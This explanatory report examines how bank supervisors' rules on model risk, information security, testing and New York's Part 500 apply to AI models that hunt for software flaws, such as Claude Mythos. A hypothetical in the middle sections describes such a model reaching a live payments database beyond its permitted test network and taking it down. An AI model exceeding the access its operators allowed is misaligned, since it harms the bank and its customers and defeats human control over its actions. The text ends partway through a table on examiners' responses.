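# How Bank Supervisors' Rules Apply to AI Models That Hunt for Security Flaws

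## What does a vulnerability-hunting model do in a bank, and who supervises its use?

A vulnerability-hunting model is an AI model that reads software code or probes running systems, tests suspected security flaws and reports them, choosing many of its own steps. Some of the largest US banks have run such models on their own software since April 2026, and financial institutions in Britain, Canada and Japan gained access to similar ones over the following months. Supervisors wrote most of the rules that govern this use before these models existed, with credit models, outsourcing contracts, hired testers and staff accounts in mind, so banks now have to work out how the rules apply.

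These tools are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The best known is Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic did not train specifically to find flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the company's own testers, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), attribute the skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The tools are also agentic AI, meaning that they pursue a goal by taking actions through other software, as well as producing text.

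### From a test copy to a repaired flaw

Bank staff first decide what the model may examine, such as the source code of one application or a copy of a payments system on a test network. Banks have published little about what happens next. The fullest public account comes from Carlini and colleagues, who worked mostly on open-source software, and a bank's arrangement may differ in detail.

They put the program and its source code in a container, a software environment cut off from the internet and other systems, and asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security vulnerability. To save effort, the model first ranked every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to hold an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles raw data from the internet or checks users' log-ins gets a 5. Separate copies of the model then each took a different file, starting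 with the highest-ranked, so that hundreds of runs would not keep finding the same flaw.

Each copy of the model reads the code and identifies a possible flaw. It runs the program to test whether the flaw is real, adds debugging code where that helps, and tries again if the result is unclear. Each run ends with either a conclusion that there is no flaw or a report with steps to reproduce the flaw and a proof-of-concept exploit, a small working attack that demonstrates it. A new copy of the model then judges whether the reported flaw is real and important enough to pursue. Human specialists check the most serious flaws. In almost all cases, nobody steered the model between the initial request and the report.

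A finding is a single suspected flaw that the tool reports. It becomes a confirmed finding once people or tests have shown that the flaw is real. By the time of Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), its programme for defenders, about nine in ten of the serious-looking findings that reviewers had assessed had been confirmed.

Since August, business customers have been able to run a later model, Claude Mythos 5, inside a packaged product that Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes. The user picks a code repository, where developers keep a program's source code, and gets back a list of findings. Each finding has a category from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch. The customer never instructs the model directly,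 which leaves less room for misuse but also gives the bank less to adjust. Where a bank lacks the source code, as with much of the software it buys, a model can work on the compiled program or attack a test copy from outside. Anthropic expected its first partners to do both, according to its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Staff then do the slower work of reproducing the flaw, deciding how much it matters in their bank, writing or obtaining a patch, testing it and releasing it. A source told Reuters that the model had found several hundred to thousands of low- to moderate-ranked weaknesses at US banks (*Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*, 2026). The same report said banks were patching in days some flaws that they might once have left for weeks. More repairs may also mean taking systems offline more often. Banks cannot simply ignore the low-ranked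 flaws, because several of the report's sources described the model combining minor weaknesses into a serious one. Bank of America brought in 1,000 outside contractors to help its 3,000 existing staff with the fixes, Kobie reported in October (*Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*, 2026).

### How it differs from a scanner and a hired tester

Banks have long used vulnerability scanners. A conventional scanner compares the software on a machine with a list of known flaws, or searches code for patterns specified by the scanner's makers. It is fast, costs little to run and gives largely consistent results, but it misses any kind of flaw that its list or patterns don't cover. Fuzzers can find some of the flaws that scanners miss by feeding a program millions of random inputs and detecting crashes.

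A flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, illustrates what both can miss. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of pixels, using the number 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". It does not limit the number of slices, so an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 of them. Slices are numbered from zero, so the last one is number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as a real neighbour, writes outside its memory and crashes. Ordinary video uses a handful of slices per frame, so it does not trigger the flaw. Anthropic reported that automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Mythos Preview found it, though Carlini and colleagues did not rate it critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

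A penetration test is closer to what the model does. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) defines it as a simulated cyberattack to find out how someone might exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Typically, a bank hires a few specialists for some weeks, agrees with them on which systems they may test and when, and receives a report at the end. Good testers combine small weaknesses into a large one and can call the bank when something looks fragile, but they cannot read everything.

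The model does some of the work that testers do, at roughly the scale of a scanner. Carlini and colleagues ran it a thousand times against OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for a total of under $20,000. It produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let a stranger crash the machine remotely. The flaw combined a missing check, harmless by itself, with a bad write to memory that normal traffic could never reach. The missing check let an attacker reach the bad write.

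The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Two runs over the same code may give different findings, and one run that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code has no flaws. This unpredictability is awkward for a bank, which must account for its controls to others.

### How banks came to use these tools

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but held it back from general release because attackers could also use it to find security flaws. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a group of launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, for defensive work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. JPMorganChase was the only bank in the launch group at the start, according to S&P Global (2026).

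On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the biggest US banks to the Treasury at short notice, including the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. The two officials wanted to make sure that the banks knew of the danger and were defending their systems, as Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) first reported. By that account, the meeting was about attackers and did not deal with how a bank should govern its own use of the model. The obvious defence was to run the model before an attacker ran one like it. Within about a week, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs had told analysts that the bank had the model and was working with Anthropic on its defences, and Morgan Stanley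 was also testing it, according to American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos*.

By mid-May Citigroup, Bank of America and Bank of New York Mellon also had access, but most smaller US banks did not. Reuters found that cost and computing power were barriers, although the large banks passed on some of what they had learned. A source told S&P Global that no euro-area bank had the model as of 8 May, and at the end of that month the governor of the Bank of England said that UK banks had not yet worked out access, according to Kutler and Weldon's *Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, offered a cyber version of its GPT-5.5 model to nine leading UK banks, Retail Banker International reported. It made the same offer to financial institutions in Canada and Japan, according to FinTech Global's *OpenAI expands GPT-5.5 Cyber rollout to major UK banks*.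 In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, and since October it has sorted users into three tiers of access.

In April there was good reason to doubt how strong these tools would be against a real bank. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, but the network had no active defenders, and the model failed in a simulation of industrial control systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level.

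That doubt has since shrunk. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute built a company network that had passed a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The testers had switched off the safeguards that the public version has. The Decoder reported that models anyone can download had matched the closed models of four months earlier at a fraction of the cost. A bank looking for such a tool in December 2026 therefore has several suppliers to consider, and it could run some models without a supplier's service.

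### The supervisors

In the United States, who supervises a bank depends largely on its charter, and a large banking group nearly always has more than one supervisor. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own banks, as well as state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and is the main federal supervisor of state-chartered banks that have not joined. State agencies charter and examine state banks, and some, most notably New York's Department of Financial Services, have their own cybersecurity regulations. At JPMorgan, the Federal Reserve oversees the parent company and the OCC oversees its main bank, so both have oversight of a tool that the whole group shares.

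The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area through joint teams with national authorities, which supervise the smaller banks. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees banks' safety and soundness, while the Financial Conduct Authority oversees their conduct. Canada's federal supervisor is the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions. Supervisors in the Asia-Pacific region include the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority.

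### Law, guidance and examination

All of these bodies issue supervisory expectations, which tell banks what supervisors look for, but only some expectations are law. In the United States, the binding ones are set out in statutes and in the regulations that agencies make under them, usually after public comment. A bank that breaches them can face a fine or a formal order. Guidance is a supervisor's published statement of sound practice, and a bank may depart from it. Since 2021, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC have committed in their own regulations not to bring enforcement action on the basis of guidance.

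Examiners read a bank's documents, interview its staff and ask questions that aren't in any rule. If they find a deficiency, they can issue a matter requiring attention, a formal notice that the bank must correct it. A general legal duty to run the bank safely and soundly backs the notice, so few banks treat an examiner's question as optional, even when the only text on the subject is guidance.

Supervisors also choose when to examine banks. The Next Web's *US regulators pause bank cyber exams* reports that in the spring of 2026 the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cyber examinations of the biggest banks so that the banks' staff could patch the flaws Mythos had uncovered, and that the OCC tried the model itself. A bank still has a legal duty to protect its systems during such a pause.

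The EU and Britain also have both binding rules and supervisory guidance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has bound financial firms directly since January 2025, while the ECB's guides describe what its supervisors hope to see. In Britain, the PRA's rulebook is binding, and its supervisory statements explain what it expects.

### One tool under several sets of rules

Suppose a bank lets a model probe what everyone believes is a test network, but a forgotten connection leads to a live payments database, which goes down. The test has failed, and an account has reached a system it should not have. The bank must ask its supplier what the model did, and ask itself why it trusted the model on that network. Each of these issues falls under a different body of rules.

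The tool is a model in the everyday sense, because its ratings guide which flaws staff repair first. If the ratings are wrong, engineers may fix minor flaws while a dangerous one stays open. Supervisors call this model risk, meaning the potential for loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Their usual remedy is validation by people who can challenge the model's developers and users. These people check that the model performs as expected and look for its limits. Whether formal guidance on model risk covers this tool depends on how the guidance defines "model".

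In most cases the bank also depends on an outside supplier for the tool, which exposes it to third-party risk. Glasswing members, for example, reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In June 2026 a US government order barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and a related but more restricted model, Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both for every customer, and it began restoring them only on 1 July, as Kutler and Weldon report. A bank that had built its patching routine around Mythos 5 would have been without it for weeks.

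Running the model is also a security test, and banks already have to test their defences. DORA requires the more important firms to undergo advanced tests that imitate real attackers, and it sets conditions on who may carry them out. A bank might want its model's runs to count towards these testing duties. The runs can also cause damage, in which case the rules on operational resilience apply. These rules concern a bank's ability to keep critical services going through a disruption and to recover them.

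Last, the tool needs access that a bank gives to few employees: source code, permission to run programs and sometimes log-in details for a network. Security staff call anyone with such access a privileged user, and information-security rules cover in detail who gets it, how the bank records its use and how the bank revokes it. Carlini and colleagues limited the model's access by sealing it in a container. More can go wrong when a model probes a bank's network. In October, Holland (2026) reported in *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs underscore security in AI plans* that JPMorgan had prohibited outside AI agents from operating within its environment, after Dimon had voiced concern about rogue agents. The bank was also the first to join Glasswing, so its objection is presumably to agents it does not control.

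## Does US model risk guidance cover such a model?

US guidance on model risk does not cover AI models that hunt for vulnerabilities. On 17 April 2026, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued new joint guidance with a footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI. A vulnerability-hunting model is generative because it produces new text and code, such as reports and exploits, and agentic because it chooses and carries out its own tests. Under the same footnote, the bank still has to work out how to control the tool.

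Bankers usually call the new text SR 26-2, after the letter number on the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance replaced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the FDIC adopted in 2017. US banks had relied on SR 11-7 for 15 years, and supervisors abroad wrote similar guidance, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

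### What counts as a model

Without the footnote, the answer would have been much less clear. The two definitions are close, and a vulnerability-hunting model fits parts of each.

| Part of the definition | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) | A vulnerability-hunting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | A quantitative method, system or approach | The same, but it must be complex | Complex software that works by calculation |
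| What it applies | Statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions | Statistical, economic or financial theories | Statistical patterns learned from text and code |
| What it produces | Quantitative estimates, even from qualitative inputs | Quantitative estimates | Mostly text and code, with some ratings |
| What falls outside | Approaches with qualitative output | Simple arithmetic, rule-based software without such theories, generative and agentic AI | Outside since April 2026 |

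Suppose the tool reports that a function in a bank's payments software writes past the end of its memory, and supplies code that makes the software crash. Engineers can run the code to test whether the report is true. The report doesn't estimate a quantity, so the tool's output doesn't fit either definition.

But the tool also produces ratings. Mythos 5, for example, gives each finding a severity rating and a confidence rating, which estimates how likely the flaw is to be real. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC listed "identifying and measuring risks" among the uses of models and discussed how to judge models that rank risks. Under the 2011 definition, a bank that let the ratings decide which flaws to repair first would have struggled to argue that the tool was not a model, though the argument would have been stronger if its engineers read every report and set their own priorities.

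Winning that argument mattered little, because the two agencies wrote in a footnote to SR 11-7 that qualitative approaches outside the definition "should also be subject to a rigorous control process".

The 2026 wording changes would not have settled whether the guidance covers such a model. CRA thinks the narrower definition may exclude some common techniques, such as the clustering methods banks use to sort customers into groups. But a frontier model is complex and based on statistics, so the doubt about its output would have remained. A conventional scanner that checks for a list of known flaws is easier to classify, because SR 26-2 excludes rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it.

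The agencies also expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets. SR 11-7 had no such threshold at the Federal Reserve or the OCC, and the FDIC's was $1 billion. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, links the new figure to the OCC's size limit for community banks. A smaller bank may still be covered if it relies on many complex models or does business beyond ordinary community banking. The US banks known to have had Mythos Preview in the spring are all far above the threshold, so none is small enough to avoid the guidance for its other models.

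### What footnote 3 leaves to the bank

The agencies' one stated reason for the exclusion is that generative and agentic models "are novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies don't suggest that these tools carry little risk. The footnote also says that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of "appropriate governance and controls for any tools, processes, or systems not covered".

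That sentence refers the bank to policies it already has, such as those on staff access, software changes and suppliers, and lists no controls of its own. Sullivan & Cromwell read it as leaving these tools subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general, and CRA warns that the exclusion is "not a free pass". Commentators disagree about whether the exclusion was wise, but these two agree on its effect, and the wording supports them.

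However, the OCC's bulletin and its news release from the same day (OCC, 2026) repeat the exclusion but omit the sentence about other controls. Anyone who read only those two documents could mistake the exclusion for an exemption from controls.

The boundary of the exclusion is also uncertain, because the guidance defines neither "generative" nor "agentic". CRA points out that agentic systems often have traditional models embedded in them. A bank could create such a mixture itself. Suppose it uses a year of findings to build an ordinary statistical model that estimates the probability that each new finding is real, and engineers check the most probable ones first. This sorting model is neither generative nor agentic, and it produces quantitative estimates, so SR 26-2 covers it if it is complex enough. The bank would still have no formal guidance for the much larger model that produces the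 findings.

### How much legal weight the guidance has

SR 26-2 is not binding. It states that it "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements" and that failing to comply will not bring supervisory criticism. SR 11-7 was also formally non-binding, but it had no such disclaimer and referred repeatedly to supervisory expectations. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, that left it unclear how supervisors would treat a bank that departed from the guidance. SR 11-7 was also more specific. For instance, it called for banks to review each model at least once a year, whereas SR 26-2 sets no timetable.

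Footnote 1 to the disclaimer preserves supervisory action for violations of law and for "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". In practice, an examiner should not criticise a bank merely for omitting a validation step that SR 26-2 describes. But if the bank trusted a model's severity ratings without ever checking them, left a dangerous flaw at the bottom of the repair list and lost a day of payments to an attacker, the examiner could treat that as an unsafe practice, whatever the guidance recommends.

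A bank's lawyer probably wouldn't get far by arguing that the tool is outside the guidance and that managing it badly therefore cannot be a failure to manage "model risk". Footnote 1 leaves some room for that argument, but the agencies' power to act against unsafe practices comes from statute, and the footnote only acknowledges it.

It is harder to judge how readily examiners would use the power. The agencies have recently raised the threshold for issuing and escalating supervisory criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that in October the most senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the agencies to scrap those policies, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

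An older dispute over SR 11-7 has added to the confusion about legal weight. In 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of the GAO before it takes effect. The Federal Reserve had not sent SR 11-7 to Congress or the GAO.

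The GAO concluded in *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) that SR 11-7 was a rule in this sense. It was an agency statement about future conduct, and it set out what the Federal Reserve expected under its power to supervise banks. The Act exempts an agency's internal procedures only if they don't substantially affect outsiders, and SR 11-7 could lead banks to change how they operated. The Federal Reserve argued that its letters did not bind anyone, but the GAO answered that Congress had meant the Act to cover non-binding guidance too.

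The GAO decided only that Congress should have had the chance to review SR 11-7. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, overstates the finding by describing it as if it gave SR 11-7 "full supervisory expectation regardless of its label". In *Congressional Review Act*, written for the Congressional Research Service, Brannon and Carey (2024) explain that an opinion like this can let Congress use the Act's procedures to overturn something an agency never submitted, as Congress first did in 2018. The GAO's reasoning might also apply to SR 26-2, although its softer wording would give the agencies more grounds to disagree. Even if it did, SR 26-2 would not become binding on banks.

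### The promised request for information

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they said they would publish a request for information "in the near future". It would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. Agencies use such requests to collect views from banks and the public before deciding what to do.

There was no public sign of the request by early December 2026, so banks know its subject but not its questions. *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a May note from the law firm Goodwin, took the plan to mean that formal guidance would follow. It also reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted an assessment of whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future". In July CRA still described the request as planned.

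Formal guidance may not follow even if the agencies issue the request. In March 2021, the same agencies and two others published an earlier request, asking how financial institutions were using AI, what governance and controls were appropriate, and what difficulties institutions had in developing or adopting it. Five years later, the agencies left generative AI out of their main guidance on models. The OCC has since given its examiners a separate framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which it considers more applicable to generative and agentic AI.

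### Principles that a bank can borrow

Nothing stops a bank from applying SR 26-2 to an excluded tool, and much of it transfers well.

The agencies begin with materiality, which combines a model's exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions. For a loan model, a bank can measure it by the size of the loan portfolio. For a model that hunts for security flaws, a rough equivalent might be the share of critical systems where its findings determine what staff repair. Assessing purpose takes judgement, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier. A trial on an app for booking meeting rooms would be close to immaterial, and the bank could record it and watch for wider use. The same tool would need far closer oversight if the bank made it the main check on a payments system and showed supervisors the results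 as proof of testing.

Materiality is separate from inherent risk, which increases with a model's complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. A frontier model has high inherent risk even when its job is trivial. The agencies also want banks to consider risk in aggregate, including weaknesses that several models share. In the method that Carlini and colleagues described, a new copy of the model judges what the first copy found, so both may well misjudge the same kinds of flaw.

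The usual safeguard is what the agencies call "effective challenge", or critical analysis by objective experts. They need the skill to criticise the model, enough independence to remain objective and enough standing in the bank to get things changed. Such experts may be hard to find for this tool because a bank's model validators have mostly worked on credit and market models, and the security engineers who understand exploits may be the ones running it. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that users are less likely to question a result that suits them. A security team that wants a short list of open flaws has little reason to complain when the tool reports few.

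Validation in SR 26-2 has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness** covers the model's design, assumptions, data and testing during development. A bank cannot see much of how Anthropic or OpenAI built a model, but the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that comparison with other models may sometimes be more practical than a study of the theory.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's output with what happened in the real world. It works well for false alarms, because engineers learn whether a reported flaw is real. It works badly for missed flaws, which may stay hidden until someone else finds them.
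- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still performs as expected when conditions change, for example when the supplier releases a new version.

Validation generally comes before a model's first use. The agencies allow a bank to use a model before validation if the business need is urgent, provided that the bank considers the model's limitations, explains them to the relevant people and adds controls, such as tighter limits on use. Banks that rushed to run Mythos Preview in April, before attackers had anything like it, had a strong case for using this exception.

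Analysts disagree about whether the agencies now expect more or less of banks that buy their models. CRA thinks they expect more, because a bank should understand a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance even when the vendor keeps the code secret. Sullivan & Cromwell thinks they expect less, which fits the texts of SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 better. In SR 11-7, the agencies already wanted banks to validate all parts of a purchased model, as they would their own, and to have contingency plans in case the vendor's product became unavailable. In SR 26-2, they do not explicitly ask for such plans. A bank that followed only SR 26-2 might have had no plan in June, when Anthropic had to disable Mythos 5 for every customer.

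### How far banks borrow them

The best evidence of what banks do in practice is a 2026 survey of 44 banks by the trade publication Risk.net, which published some of the results in *Model risk managers see growing regulatory divergence*. The survey covers generative AI in general, so it is only an indirect guide to how banks run security tools.

Most of the banks had set up AI governance committees. They were building their controls for generative AI alongside model risk management, with responsibility split between teams. Even so, model risk teams were taking on more AI work without more resources, which suggests that banks send AI to these teams whether or not US guidance covers it. Most banks also expected supervisors to scrutinize model risk less in the United States and more in Europe, which gives a bank that operates in both a reason to keep its older practices.

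Banks seem to have carried over the principle of testing most readily. Many were automating their tests of generative AI, in some cases by having one language model grade another's answers, though few approved a model on that basis without human sign-off. But only a few banks formally evaluated whether the people checking an AI's work were effective, and many of the others relied on judgement.

Record-keeping was weaker still. A third of the banks kept no logs for their generative AI models, and few of the rest reviewed users' prompts systematically. If a vulnerability-hunting model took down a live database at a bank that kept no logs, staff would have trouble working out what it had done.

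## Which binding US rules apply when the model guidance does not?

The main binding rules are the information security standards that US banks have had to follow since 2001. Every bank must assess threats to customer information, limit access to it, test its defences and oversee the suppliers that handle it. The standards do not mention AI, but they apply to a vulnerability-hunting model as they do to any other security tool. New York adds more detailed duties for the banks it charters or licenses. Since autumn 2026, however, federal examiners have needed stronger grounds to make a bank correct poor practice.

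### The information security standards

National banks follow the OCC's *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards*, which form Appendix B to Part 30 of the federal banking regulations. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC have matching versions for the banks they supervise. Despite their name, these guidelines carry more weight than guidance such as SR 26-2. Most provisions set out what a bank "shall" do, and they rest on the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which protects customers' financial data, and section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. Under section 39, an agency can require a bank that doesn't meet the standards to submit a plan to correct the problem. If the bank doesn't submit an acceptable plan or carry it out, the agency can issue an order and fine the bank for breaching it.

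The standards protect records that contain customers' private information, along with the systems a bank uses to store, transmit or protect those records. They clearly cover a payments application, and probably also the model a bank uses to protect it. They probably don't cover an app for booking meeting rooms, unless an attacker could use it to reach customer records.

The agencies' general safety-and-soundness standards, in Appendix A, also apply to systems that hold no customer data. According to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026), they require, among other things, effective risk assessment, adequate procedures to safeguard assets, and internal audits that adequately test and review information systems. These standards cover the booking app too, but they are too general to be much help in deciding how to run the tool.

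### Assessing threats and limiting access

Under the security standards, a bank must identify reasonably foreseeable internal and external threats to customer information, judge how likely and how damaging each one is, and decide whether its controls are sufficient. Vulnerability-hunting models belong in that assessment as both external and internal threats. Attackers may run one against the bank, and since the Treasury meeting in April, a large bank could not easily call that unforeseeable. The bank's own model could alter or destroy records on a system it was only supposed to examine, and an employee could steal the exploits it writes.

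A bank must also adjust its security programme when technology changes, so an assessment from 2025 that covers neither threat is out of date. The bank does not have to buy such a model. It could patch faster or use more human testers instead, if it can show that those measures are enough.

The OCC requires a bank to consider a list of security measures and adopt those the bank concludes are appropriate. The list includes access controls that admit only authorised individuals, dual control, separation of duties, background checks on employees and monitoring for intrusions. The drafters plainly had people in mind, since measures such as background checks cannot apply to a model. A sensible reading is that each account the model uses should belong to a named employee who is responsible for it, and should give access only to the systems the task requires.

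Separation of duties is easier to apply. The account that finds a flaw should not also be able to release the patch, and Anthropic's packaged product already requires a person to approve every patch. Monitoring is harder because a model testing an exploit looks much like an intruder. The staff who watch the network need to know when the model is running, but they should not start dismissing every alarm that looks like one the model would trigger.

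Because each bank decides which measures suit it, an examiner could more easily criticise a bank that never considered limiting the model than one that weighed the options and chose modest limits.

### Can the model's runs count as a required test?

A bank must regularly test the key controls, systems and procedures of its security programme. Its risk assessment determines how often and how it tests them. The standards do not prescribe a method or limit testing to humans, so running a model can count as a test if it checks one of those controls, systems or procedures.

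If the model tries to get past the log-in checks on a copy of the bank's online banking service, it is testing a key control. If it reads the service's source code and lists memory errors, the bank learns something useful about the software but not whether its staff would notice an intruder or cut one off in time. The model can therefore replace part of a bank's testing programme, but probably not all of it. A bank that relies on a run with no findings should record how many times it ran the model and on what.

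Independence is harder. Tests should be the work of outsiders, or of staff independent of those who develop or maintain the security programme, or else such people should review them. (The verb here is "should", where most of the neighbouring provisions have "shall".)

If a bank's developers use Claude to write a payments module and its security team then uses Claude to search the module for flaws, using the same model twice breaks no rule, because the standards define independence by people's jobs. The bank would fail the independence requirement if the team that maintains the security programme both ran the model and approved the results. It could fix this by having internal auditors or an outside firm review the work.

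That would satisfy the wording, but perhaps not its purpose. An auditor who reads only the final report cannot see what the model missed, and a model may well miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. The standards don't require a bank to use another supplier's model, or human testers for the most critical code, but either could reduce this risk.

### What if the model sees customer data?

The standards define a "service provider" as a person or company that maintains, processes or is permitted access to customer information through services it provides directly to the bank. A model that reads only source code may never handle customer information, in which case its supplier does not meet this definition.

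If developers have left real account records in a test file, or if the bank lets the model examine a live database and the supplier's servers process what it reads, the bank must choose the supplier with appropriate care and require it by contract to protect the information. If the bank's risk assessment shows a need, it must also monitor the supplier, for example by reviewing audits or summaries of test results. The word "directly" creates some doubt when a bank reaches the model through a cloud company. The cloud company would plainly be a service provider, but whether the model's developer is one too may depend on the contracts. Separate supplier guidance and the Bank Service Company Act are also relevant to the relationship.

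A model may reach systems that nobody has permitted it to access, as in the earlier example, where a forgotten connection lets a model on a test network reach a live payments database. Guidance attached to the standards covers unauthorised access to customer information, which seems to include access by a model that exceeds its operators' limits, even if nobody meant harm. Under that guidance, the bank should identify which systems and types of information the model reached, contain the problem, and tell its main federal regulator as soon as possible if sensitive customer information was involved. A separate rule sets a 36-hour deadline for reporting the most serious computer-security incidents.

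The board or one of its committees must also approve the security programme and receive a report at least once a year. The report should cover test results, breaches and supplier arrangements, so a bank that relies heavily on the model should expect its directors to hear about it.

### Heightened standards for large national banks

The OCC holds its larger banks to further standards for risk governance and board oversight, in Appendix D to Part 30. These divide responsibility among internal audit, an independent risk management function and front-line units, which are accountable for the risks they create. Front-line units can include teams that provide technology services, so a security team that runs the model would often count as one. Such a team could not be the only judge of whether its own use of the model was safe. The security standards are narrower on this point because they call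 for independence mainly in testing.

The threshold is $50 billion in average total consolidated assets, as the OCC confirmed in June. A smaller bank is also covered if its parent controls a covered bank, or if the OCC decides that its operations are highly complex or otherwise present heightened risk. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion. As of early September, its list of final rules for 2026 did not include this change.

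The proposal would free 26 of the 31 largest national banks from the standards and leave five covered, according to MLex's *US Senator Warren urges OCC to revoke proposal removing 26 big banks* (2026), which summarises a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren. The OCC estimated that eight would remain covered, as American Banker's *Warren says OCC rule limits oversight to 5 banks* reported. The main banks of JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo each have well over $1 trillion in assets and would remain covered. The change would matter more for the next tier of banks, many of which are only now getting access to these models.

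### New York's Part 500

New York's Department of Financial Services sets binding cybersecurity rules in Part 500 of its regulations. The rules cover firms that operate under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws. They do not cover national banks, because their charters are federal. But Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon, two of the first banks to get Mythos Preview, both run their main US banks under New York charters. The state also licenses many branches of foreign banks.

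Part 500 sets more specific testing requirements than the federal standards do. A bank must have a qualified internal or external party carry out a penetration test from both inside and outside its systems at least once a year. It must also run automated vulnerability scans, at a frequency based on its risk assessment and promptly after any material system change, and manually review whatever the scans don't cover. It must repair vulnerabilities in a timely way, giving priority to those that pose the most risk.

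A vulnerability-hunting model could easily count as an automated scan, because the scan's purpose is to discover, analyse and report vulnerabilities. It is less certain that using the model would count as the annual penetration test. Part 500 describes that test as assessors trying to defeat a system's security features, so searching source code alone would not qualify. Having the model attack from inside and outside the bank's systems would come much closer. The "qualified party" would then most naturally be the people running the model, who would need enough skill to direct it and judge its results. A cautious bank would put a named tester in charge and record what that person did.

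The duty to repair flaws has no fixed deadline. A model that produces thousands of findings makes the duty harder to meet, because the bank must rank them by risk and may have to defend the ranking. Each year, the bank's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must certify that the bank materially complied with Part 500 or acknowledge that it did not. They would be unwise to certify compliance based on severity ratings that nobody had checked.

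### What federal supervisors can do when a bank runs the tool badly

The statute that lets the agencies act against "unsafe or unsound" practices does not define the phrase. Some courts have used a description that John Horne, a federal regulator, gave Congress in 1966. It covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences", if it continued, would be abnormal risk, loss or damage.

The OCC and the FDIC replaced this with a narrower definition in a joint rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 1 September and in force since 2 November. The same rule limits when their examiners can issue a matter requiring attention. Examiners now have three main responses to imprudent conduct:

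| Response | What the agency must show | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness in the bank's policies, practices, condition or operations | Nothing |
| Matter requiring attention | Imprudent conduct that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm in current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, or that has already caused it | Correct the problem |
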